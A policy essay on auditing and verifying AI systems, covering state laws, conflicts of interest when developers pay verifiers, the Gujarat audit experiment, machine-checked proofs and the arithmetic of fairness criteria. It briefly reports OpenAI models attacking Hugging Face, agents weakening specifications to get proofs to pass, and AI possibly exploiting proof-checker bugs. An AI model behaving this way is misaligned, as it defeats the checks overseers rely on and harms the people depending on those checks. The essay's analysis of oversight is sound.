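| Connecticut (HB 5222) | Law since May, as a pilot | Yes, through risk standards | Yes, up to five | No |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Law since July | No, developers write their own safety frameworks | No | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| Ohio (HB 628) | Introduced in December 2025, not passed by October | No, verifiers choose which risks to assess | It would | No |
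| Virginia (HB 797) | Law since April | Study only | Study only | Study only |

No state combines all three. The federal FRONTIER Act would come closer by requiring the largest labs to hire licensed verifiers. Bramwell (2026) points out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law relies on a profession that does not exist yet. Illinois could borrow California's criteria, but they may not be ready until just before the audits begin.

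### Checking a use instead of a model

In a paper published in November, Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. Some of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI in everyday settings and might gain business from a wider remit. But they have a point, since a hospital could not learn from tests for catastrophic risks whether the dosing tool works for its own patients.

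Proponents want each finding to cover one defined use. The verifier would record the version it tested, the tool's purpose, who uses it, what data it receives and which decisions people make themselves. If a verifier passed a hospital's dosing tool for adult wards, the hospital could not cite that result when it started using the tool for children.

Many uses would need no outside check. The same model might screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening would justify hiring a verifier. Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to decide which uses need a verifier, based on how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable those people are, whether they can contest a decision, and whether a regulator already covers the use. If verifiers decided this themselves, they could create demand for their own services.

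The results should also reach the people who depend on the tool. The developer and the body overseeing verifiers would get the full report, the hospital would get the parts relevant to its own use, and the public would get a short statement of what the verifier tested, the result and its limits.

Finally, checks should continue after a tool is in use and draw on incident reports. The developer may update the tool, the hospital may start treating different patients, or doctors may begin accepting recommendations without reading them. An annual audit, as in Illinois, could miss a version that a lab releases and replaces between audits.

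Checking each use of an AI system would give verifiers many more customers, which would help competition, but it could be expensive. In the earlier example, experts spent 500 hours establishing the right answers for 3,000 test doses. Repeating that work at 1,000 hospitals would take 500,000 hours. Verifiers would have to share most of the testing and check only what differs between hospitals.

### When the developer picks and pays the checker

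Suppose a verifier charges the maker of the dosing tool $100,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for four more years. This year it finds that the tool recommends too many dangerous doses. If it reports this, the maker will hire someone else, and the verifier will lose $400,000 in future fees. If it passes the tool and is caught, it will lose its licence, which is worth $2 million to it. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected loss from a false pass is $200,000, so a verifier that cared only about money would pass the tool.

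The state could change this by raising the chance of discovering a dishonest report above 20%. It could also assign verifiers by lottery. A verifier would then lose no future business by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of discovery would make honesty more profitable than dishonesty.

California's SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay the verifier, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This safeguard does not fix the problem. In the example, the fee is $100,000 whatever the result, but the verifier is still tempted to be lenient to win next year's contract. Anthropic's draft bill does not require evaluators to have a licence, so the threat of losing one could not deter them.

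A maker that shops around can get a false pass even if every verifier is honest. If each verifier has a 10% chance of missing the dangerous doses, a maker that tries seven and publishes only the best result has about a 52% chance of a pass (1 − 0.9⁷). Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to record a plan before testing starts. If an oversight body received every plan and every result, the maker could not hide the failures.

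Frontier labs already choose and pay many of their outside evaluators. In 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of tokens, the units by which AI companies bill for model use, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. An investigator with fewer credits would have had to do less, though OpenAI's funding does not show that METR was lenient.

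### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and report to the state's pollution board. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, when a proper one cost between 20,000 and 40,000, and some auditors probably took no measurements.

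Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants, most of them in textiles, during 2009 and 2010. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the others under the old one. For the 233 plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
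- They sent other experts to repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits, typically within about a week.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate auditors more.

Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for particles in chimney smoke were just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it). When independent experts measured the same plants, only 19% of readings were in that range. Under the new system, the share in that range was 39% for the auditors and 14% for the experts. Misreporting fell by more than half but did not disappear.

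Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a standard measure of organic waste in water averaged roughly 150 milligrams per litre at these plants and 300 at the others. Particles in smoke averaged under 200 parts per million, compared with over 250 at the others, though the limit was 150.

Adding government inspections achieved less. In a separate part of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues raised the average number of inspections per plant from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Plants received more than twice as many citations, but costly penalties hardly increased, and the fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

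The experiment changed several things about the audits at once, so it can't show how much each change mattered. Higher pay may account for some of the improvement, since plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost at about $580 per plant each year and the benefit at more than $7,000, but considered both figures too uncertain to prove that society gained overall.

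Gujarat's old system closely resembled a market of licensed, competing verifiers. It differed from Hadfield and Clark's proposal mainly in that nobody regularly checked whether the auditors' reports were true. The experiment therefore supports Hadfield and Clark's insistence on strong government oversight, but it counts against letting companies choose who checks them.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe how investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, when the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. At about the same time, US financial rules began to rely on ratings from a few approved agencies. An issuer that wanted to sell to banks or pension funds needed a good rating from an approved agency, and if one refused, the issuer could try another.

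Credit rating agencies gave Enron a high rating almost until its bankruptcy in 2001. In 2008 they abruptly cut whole classes of mortgage securities from the top grade to junk.

This is weaker evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment, because there was no comparison group and payment was not the only problem. The Securities and Exchange Commission protected the agencies from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings, and a 2006 law barred the commission from regulating their methods. But one episode suggests that the market rewarded leniency. After errors forced Standard & Poor's to withdraw some ratings, it won back business by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

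The history of credit rating also shows how the threat of revoking a licence can lose its force. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominate the market, and so many rules and contracts depend on their ratings that regulators can hardly remove either one. If only two verifiers understood frontier models, a government that suspended one would leave the other with a monopoly and a long queue. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each verifier's share of the market, which would help only if other competent verifiers existed.

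### Which safeguards carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest to copy. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would select and pay the verifiers. US public companies already pay compulsory fees to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. The fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries, as the METR inquiry shows. The law would also have to require access to models, because money alone would not secure it. Kalkar and colleagues would also let a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information.

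Random assignment is harder to reconcile with Hadfield and Clark's original idea, which relies on companies' freedom to switch verifiers to keep costs down. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, verifiers would submit bids, and the administrator would rule out unqualified ones before comparing prices or rotating the work. Verifiers would still compete, but for the approval of an administrator who doesn't sell the product. When the product could harm patients or strangers, this seems well worth the loss of choice. A bank that hires a verifier to check whether its own software misses fraud has less need for an assigned one, because it wants to know the truth.

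Measurements could be easier to repeat for AI than for chimneys, because smoke changes from day to day, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the verifier tested. For the dosing tool, a second team could rerun the 3,000 cases and compare the answers. But if the test is badly designed, rerunning it will only reproduce the bad result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend. Two competent teams may agree on every score and still disagree about whether a model could help someone make a virus.

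With AI, an overseer can also test verifiers by planting known faults, which was impractical in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical scheme in which an overseer secretly puts an extra $20 in a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. Doing the same with pollution would have meant asking factories to pollute more. An AI overseer could, for example, put a wrong limit for patients with kidney disease in a private copy of the dosing tool and see whether the verifier finds it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest hiding test cases among evaluators' ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do.

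California's law sets no penalty for a developer whose product fails, and Gujarat's extra inspections suggest that checks achieve little without one.

### Who would judge the verifiers

Hadfield and Clark give this job to the government, and accept that it would need its own technical experts. Private audits of medical device manufacturers offer a working model. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single private audit of a manufacturer's quality management, and officials sit in on some of the audits. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, according to Clark and Hadfield. This growth shows that manufacturers prefer one audit to several, but not that devices became safer. The manufacturers also still pay the auditors.

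Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body that would approve verifiers for particular kinds of work and review random cases, high-risk cases and complaints. It could be private, like the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. It would not evaluate AI systems itself, and a separate panel would repeat evaluations when someone disputed the result. Most of these institutions do not exist yet. Many evaluators also share friends and assumptions with the frontier labs' staff, so they may overlook the same risks even without a financial incentive.

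California gives the job of setting standards to its Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers will be the verifiers' customers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". The agency could reduce that danger by letting the engineers advise on test methods but deciding itself how many failures to allow.

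Elected governments would have to make the same choice under Hadfield and Clark's scheme. If a legislature asks only for "high confidence" that a model is safe, the experts who grant the licences will decide what failure rate is acceptable, and verifiers will compete to satisfy them. Without an accident record, the legislature may have no better source for that number than the experts, but it could at least require them to publish it and explain why they chose it.

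## The case for machine-checked proofs against public specifications

The auditors in Gujarat could write down readings they had never taken, and the state could catch them only by sending someone else to measure again. A formal proof is much harder to fake, because a proof checker applies fixed rules to every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. Supporters of this approach want AI systems to supply such proofs with their output. Anyone could then run the checker without having to trust the AI, its developer or a licensed verifier.

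Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that language models suit this work because made-up steps do no harm when the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again. Checking is also far easier than searching. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps, with two possible moves at each. A blind search might have to try 2⁴⁰ sequences, about a trillion, but the checker reads only 40 steps. If an AI guesses a useful halfway point, it can search for each half separately, which takes at most 2 × 2²⁰ attempts, or about two million.

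A proof checker can be short enough for one person to read. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions one with 300 lines of code that can check proofs from all of mainstream mathematics.

### From locked hardware to proof-carrying output

Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. In Necula's scheme, a program from an untrusted source comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to powerful AI and dangerous equipment. Computer chips would run only code that comes with a proof of safety, and machines that make DNA would fill only orders that come with one. AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people would keep control of the specification. They compare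 this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the standards. Those standards would be "agreed upon by society", which leaves open who would write them.

They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. A theorem by Kurt Gödel implies that if a safety property has no proof, then some situation consistent with the assumptions violates it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find that situation. This argument holds for a computer that engineers have described completely, although the proof may be too long to find. For a machine that acts on the outside world, a safety property may lack a proof only because the description left something out.

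David Dalrymple and colleagues generalized the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the model.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally hoped the programme would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for changing course. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training its own models to building tools. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now funds open-source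 software that helps AI agents write and check proofs, starting with cybersecurity. People can use these tools without waiting for governments to agree.

Also in May 2026, Avni and colleagues set out their scheme for "proof-carrying output", a term that had already appeared in *Specifications* (2024). One of their three case studies is a tax calculation, which would work like this:

1. A named authority, here the tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can evaluate. For an input x and an output y, φ(x, y) = 1 if the output complies.
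2. The taxpayer supplies signed documents and answers to multiple-choice questions. These are x.
3. The AI returns the tax due, y, with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1.
4. The taxpayer runs an independent checker on the proof.
5. Before paying, the taxpayer records a sealed digital fingerprint of the question, rule, answer, proof, time and checker version on a ledger that nobody can rewrite.
6. If the tax office audits the return, the taxpayer reveals the proof, and the auditor confirms that it matches the fingerprint.

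The ledger prevents the taxpayer from substituting a better proof after the audit begins.

For an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf, Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows how to turn a rule into an equation that equals zero exactly when the agent obeys the rule. Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount matches and the money goes to account 17 or account 42. Let p be the payment, i the invoice amount and a the account number. The rule becomes:

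(p − i)² + (a − 17)²(a − 42)² = 0

Squares are never negative, so the sum is zero only if both parts are zero. The second part is zero if the account is either of the two. If an agent pays £950 on a £900 invoice, the sum is at least 2,500, and the bank rejects the payment. Cryptography can convince the bank that the equation holds without revealing the invoice. Gabbay and a colleague are still working on a practical version.

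### What AI has proved about software

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced the largest demonstration so far. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

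The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 of the project's test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. The core of Rocq, a widely used proof checker, confirmed the proofs. No amount of fuzzing could establish this, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

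The guarantee covers only a program running on a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, though Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported an end-to-end proof for an x86 program a week later. The guarantee doesn't cover a 70-megabyte file or any part of a library that the 239 test programs never call. Where Claude had to repair a bug first, the proof covers only the repaired code, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old version.

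The property is also modest, since an image library that turned every photograph into a black square would satisfy it unless the test program checked the picture. By comparison, the proof for seL4, a small operating system core of about 8,700 lines, shows that the code does everything its specification requires. The seL4 project took about 20 person-years, while Claude's work took a few weeks.

Claude's proofs are 180 million lines long according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026). Nobody could read proofs of either length, but people only need to read the specification and the model of the machine, which are far shorter.

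*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project that proved several security properties of the main software library behind the messaging service Signal. One of them is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and depend on about 26,000 lines that people must trust. At 50 lines an hour, a careful reviewer working full time would need about three months to read the trusted lines and about 65 years to read the proofs.

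### The sorting program that returns nothing

An AI could prove that the output of a sorting program is always in ascending order even if the program always returns an empty list, and a proof checker would be right to accept the proof.

Suppose the customer who ordered the program notices the missing items and adds that the output must contain the same items as the input. If this only means that every item in either list also appears in the other, the program can still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. The specification must require both that each item in the output is no greater than any item after it and that every value appears exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

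Even this specification sets no time limit, so a program that takes a thousand years would pass. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what "ascending" means. German dictionaries file ä with a, while Swedish ones put it after z. Both orders are correct, and a proof can't settle which one to use. A company with customers in both countries needs someone with the authority to decide, who must also answer for the records that the first version lost.

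People who write specifications professionally make similar mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, examined a benchmark that tests whether AI can write verified programs. They judged 80 of its 161 reference specifications to be arguably wrong, though the benchmark's creators had accepted every one. Some of these judgements are open to dispute, but even if only half are right, about a quarter of the specifications are wrong, which is a high error rate for answer keys.

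AI can introduce subtler errors when it writes the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately gave an AI the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The AI translated the claim into formal language but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

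Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in saying that specifications need experts. However, they cite several independent studies. In one, the computer accepted 89.5% of the formal statements an AI agent produced, but only 60.5% matched the original's meaning. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement when the program has a bug.

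One defence is to test the specification before proving anything. The customer could write obviously bad sorting programs, including one that returns an empty list, and see whether any passes. ARIA is funding tools that search for such cases. Testing catches only the failures somebody thinks to look for, so it works better for sorting, where everyone knows what the program should do, than for an AI that advises on tax or medicine.

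### When nobody has an agreed model of the world

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and maintains a testing tool that about a million developers use, but in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he argues that supporters overstate what formal verification can do for AI safety.

Hatfield-Dodds's first objection is that even a small modern AI model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept this. They expect AI to discover useful methods and then express them as ordinary code, which other programs can verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code would match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He is probably right about a task like finding tumours in scans, since nobody can write down exactly what a tumour looks like. Proof-carrying output avoids the need to verify the model by checking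 each answer instead, but it also needs a rule that defines a correct answer.

He also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines require proof that a sequence is safe for humans. That would mean knowing how any possible sequence could affect the human body, which he describes as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

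A weaker rule would be practical now. The machine could require proof that the order matches nothing on a list of known dangerous sequences, much as many suppliers already screen their orders. But this proof would not rule out a new pathogen, which would not be on the list. Someone would also have to maintain the list and decide how close a match is too close.

Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being accurate in every detail. A proof about an aircraft's controls can cover every wind up to a speed higher than any on record, so engineers do not have to predict the actual wind. Ammann also wants systems to keep checking whether their observations fit the model, with a backup controller ready to take over. This monitoring is useful because the guarantee holds only while the model's assumptions do. One critic, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*,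 overlooks this in calling monitoring pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee.

The reply is much less convincing for social life. In another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. An engineer can set a limit on wind speed, but nobody knows how to set a comparable limit on the ways one person can mislead another. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, so their scheme could not cover most of what people ask chatbots for. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes only the modest claim that the approach deserves serious investment, but may not succeed and will not remove every risk from AI.

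*Conditioning Predictive Models* objected in 2023 that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI. The set of outputs they can verify has grown quickly since then, mostly in software and mathematics, where people had already agreed on formal definitions. Making proofs easier to produce does not create such definitions for medicine or law.

Hatfield-Dodds's last objection concerns people who do not want AI outputs checked. He accepts that AI should help to write verified software, but says this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself. Anyone can turn an AI tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer automatically. A bank can refuse payments that arrive without a proof, but someone running a downloaded model at home need not ask for one. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with a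 global standard for chips, which would require at least as much international agreement as the gatekeepers that ARIA no longer counts on.

### Who controls the checker, the definitions and the specification

Lean, the proof checker that Google used for Signal, began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Since 2023, its development has been led by a non-profit that its creator, Leonardo de Moura, co-founded and that is funded largely by philanthropists. Anyone can propose changes to Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, and discuss them in public, but only a few dozen maintainers can accept them, and the maintainers choose new maintainers themselves.

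Disputes about the checker are the easiest to settle. A critic who thinks Lean is faulty can try to make it accept a proof that 0 = 1. If this works, the argument is over and the developers fix the bug. Such bugs do occur, and Rocq's developers publish a list of theirs. Keles reports that whenever a new Lean proof appears, people now consider whether an AI might have exploited a bug. Several independent programs can recheck Lean's proofs, so a faulty proof would have to pass all of them.

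Definitions have no such test. In Mathlib, dividing any number by zero gives zero, a convention that makes many theorems shorter. Mathematicians who use the library know this, but a regulator might not. Suppose a standard for the dosing tool requires that the number of dangerous doses divided by the number of test cases be at most 1 in 1,000. A company that ran no tests would have zero dangerous doses in zero cases. Under Mathlib's convention its rate would be zero, so it could prove that it had met the standard.

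Someone who dislikes a Mathlib definition can argue for another one. If the maintainers refuse, the licence allows anyone to copy the library and change it. Mathlib's community did something similar with Lean, the proof checker itself, when Microsoft's developers stopped work on Lean 3 to build its successor. Volunteers maintained their own version of Lean 3 for several years, but eventually they had to follow the developers to Lean 4. They finished moving Mathlib, by then about a million lines, in July 2023.

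When Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, there was an obvious statement to check it against. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof took 11 days and 13 million lines. Anthropic compared the theorem Claude had proved with Mathlib's statement of it, and confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Hospitals have no equivalent statement of what a safe dose is. Mathematicians can work with two definitions of the same thing as long as each paper states which one it uses, but if each company could copy a public specification and adjust it, each would have written its own standard.

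| What people have to trust | Who controls it | How a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's checker | The non-profit that develops it | Someone proves a false statement, and the developers fix the bug |
| Mathlib's definitions | A few dozen maintainers | The maintainers decide after public discussion, and critics can copy and change the library |
| The Signal specification | Google DeepMind | Critics can publish a better one, but nobody has to use it |
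| A tax rule for proof-carrying output | The tax office | A court or legislature can overrule the office |

Proposals meant to avoid trusted institutions tend to reintroduce them at this stage. Avni and colleagues need a "named authority" to publish φ. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) would package add-ons for AI agents with proofs that any user can recheck, but someone specially authorised must still sign a statement of how thoroughly each add-on has been verified. Gabbay says outright that governance must deal with the gap between the specification and what people need, because mathematics cannot close it.

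Machine-checked proofs make the authority's job smaller and easier to watch. Whoever writes a specification makes one judgement that everyone can read, while a pollution auditor makes a new one at every factory, often in private. A lenient rule is therefore easier to spot than a lenient auditor, but only if somebody competent looks. Weaknesses have survived even in published cryptographic standards. Proofs also do not stop people from lying about the facts. Avni and colleagues' scheme does not check whether the inputs are true, so a factory could prove that a reading was within the legal limit even if nobody had taken it.

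If hardware enforced a specification everywhere, control over its text would become extremely valuable. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest formal rules for changing the rules, such as an exact voting procedure, but someone would have to decide who gets a vote. They admit that no technical work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its government.

Ammann treats these as open research questions. A specification includes a choice about how much risk is acceptable, and ARIA is looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate over that choice, including bargaining methods for combining their preferences. Whoever writes a rule for fair lending, for example, would have to choose between rival measures of fairness. She also notes that how useful a proof is depends on which parties are willing to act on it. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not yet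 decided who will maintain the programme's tools and set standards for them after that.

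## Whether verification criteria can be neutral

A lender's software can satisfy one measure of fairness and fail another, and a proof checker cannot determine which measure the lender should use. If criteria like these were technical facts, a committee of experts could settle them, and it would matter little who appointed the committee. If they are choices between people's interests, engineers have no special claim to make them. Supporters of expert committees tend to treat criteria as technical, while those who favour a government agency tend to treat them as political.

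Fairness is a good place to test the two views because the conflict between its measures is arithmetic, and both sides accept the arithmetic.

### Two groups and one tool

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either group. Both were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used one equation to show why:

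FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

The equation follows from the definition of PPV as the share of flags that are correct. In a group of N people, the program correctly flags TPR × p × N and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones must give (1 − PPV)/PPV, and solving for FPR then gives the equation.

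Suppose a benefits agency uses a tool to screen two groups of 1,000 people for fraud. In group A, 50% have committed fraud, and in group B, 20% have. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who committed fraud, and 80% of its flags are correct.

In group A, the tool catches 400 of the 500 guilty people. Since 80% of its flags are correct, it flags 500 people in all, including 100 of the 500 innocent people (20%). In group B, it catches 160 of the 200 guilty people and flags 200 people in all, including 40 of the 800 innocent people (5%). An innocent person in group A is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

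With this tool, the agency can equalise the risk to innocent people only by giving up something else. The table shows two ways to do it.

| What the agency does | Innocent people accused (A / B) | Guilty people caught (A / B) | Accusations that are correct (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool as it is | 20% / 5% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Drops three in four flags in A at random | 5% / 5% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
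| Makes the tool less accurate for B | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 50% |

Dropping flags lets another 300 guilty people in group A escape. Making the tool worse for group B gets another 120 innocent people accused without catching any more fraud.

Experts can reduce the problem by improving the tool. If it caught 95% of the fraud in each group and 95% of its flags in each group were correct, it would accuse only 5% of innocent people in group A and 1.25% in group B. But an innocent person in group A would still be four times as likely to be accused, because when both rates are equal across the groups, the ratio depends only on the base rates. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool never accuses an innocent person.

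In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the true positive rate and positive predictive value had been equal for both groups, those base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. The base rates are also open to dispute because they come from records of new arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups reflects policing.

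How much the gap matters depends on what happens to the people the program flags. Suppose flagged defendants get 12 months in prison and the others get 2. If the false positive rate is 20% in one group and 5% in the other, people who would not have reoffended serve (12 − 2) × (0.20 − 0.05) = 1.5 months longer on average in the first group. But Chouldechova notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help, such as support after a conviction. Being wrongly flagged may then benefit a person, and the group with the higher false positive rate could be better off.

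Even a program used on a single group requires a judgement about whose losses matter more. Suppose missing a reoffender is c times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. It then makes sense to flag a person whose chance of reoffending is r when r × c is greater than 1 − r, that is, when r is above 1/(1 + c). Chouldechova cites estimates of c from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6 the program should flag anyone with a risk above 28%, and at 15 anyone above about 6%. A statistician can calculate the threshold from c but can't calculate c itself. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

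### The four-fifths rule

Officials have nevertheless made such a choice. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US agencies adopted guidelines on hiring tests, which have been used ever since. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often. A ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the test disadvantages that group. If an employer hires 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. The employer can still defend the test by showing that it predicts how well people do the job.

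*Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009) traces the number 0.8, which does not follow from any theorem, to a panel of 32 professionals that California assembled in 1971. By later accounts, it was a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%.

The rule is also crude. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, found in simulations that it often signalled adverse impact when the groups did not differ. This is likely when few people are assessed. If 20 men and 20 women each have a 50% chance of passing a test, the ratio falls below 0.8 about 46% of the time. The rule can also miss real differences when the numbers are large. If an employer selects 6,000 of 10,000 men and 4,900 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, but chance could hardly explain a gap of 1,100 people. The guidelines let officials allow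 for both problems, but the basic rule has lasted partly because anyone with a list of applicants can apply it.

The rule is a loose version of what Chouldechova calls statistical parity, under which a program selects the same share of each group. She thinks this suits hiring but is hard to justify for predicting crime. So a criterion that works well in one field may be a poor choice in another.

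### Applying the rule to AI, and its standing now

Cofone points out in Just Security that the agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing job discrimination law applied to AI selection tools, but the agency removed the document from its website in January 2025.

AI hiring tools often rank applicants and leave the employer to decide how many to accept. The ratio between two groups' acceptance rates depends on that decision. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve, with group B's average 0.3 standard deviations lower. If the employer accepts 90% of group A, it accepts about 84% of group B, and the ratio is 0.93. If it accepts half of group A, the ratio is 0.76. If it accepts 10%, the ratio is 0.57. The seller cannot certify that the tool passes, because the same tool passes at one employer and fails at another.

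Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*, raise a different problem, which is that people can game a ratio once it becomes a target. The rule was a way to review a hiring process that someone had challenged, but AI developers now use ratios like it as targets while they build a model. An employer that had accepted 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women could raise the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates to 0.8 by admitting 30 more women by lottery, without making the tool any better at recognising good workers. US law has barred employers since 1991 from adjusting test results by race or sex, so an employer could not do this openly. But a developer could train hundreds of versions of a model and keep one that happens to pass. That version may not pass on next year's applicants.

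Software packages for measuring fairness have spread the ratio further. Watkins and Chen (2024) describe how these packages turned the rule into a metric called "disparate impact", which captures the legal idea imperfectly. A developer who sees a score of 0.85 may think the test satisfies the law, although a court would also ask whether it predicts performance and whether a fairer one was available.

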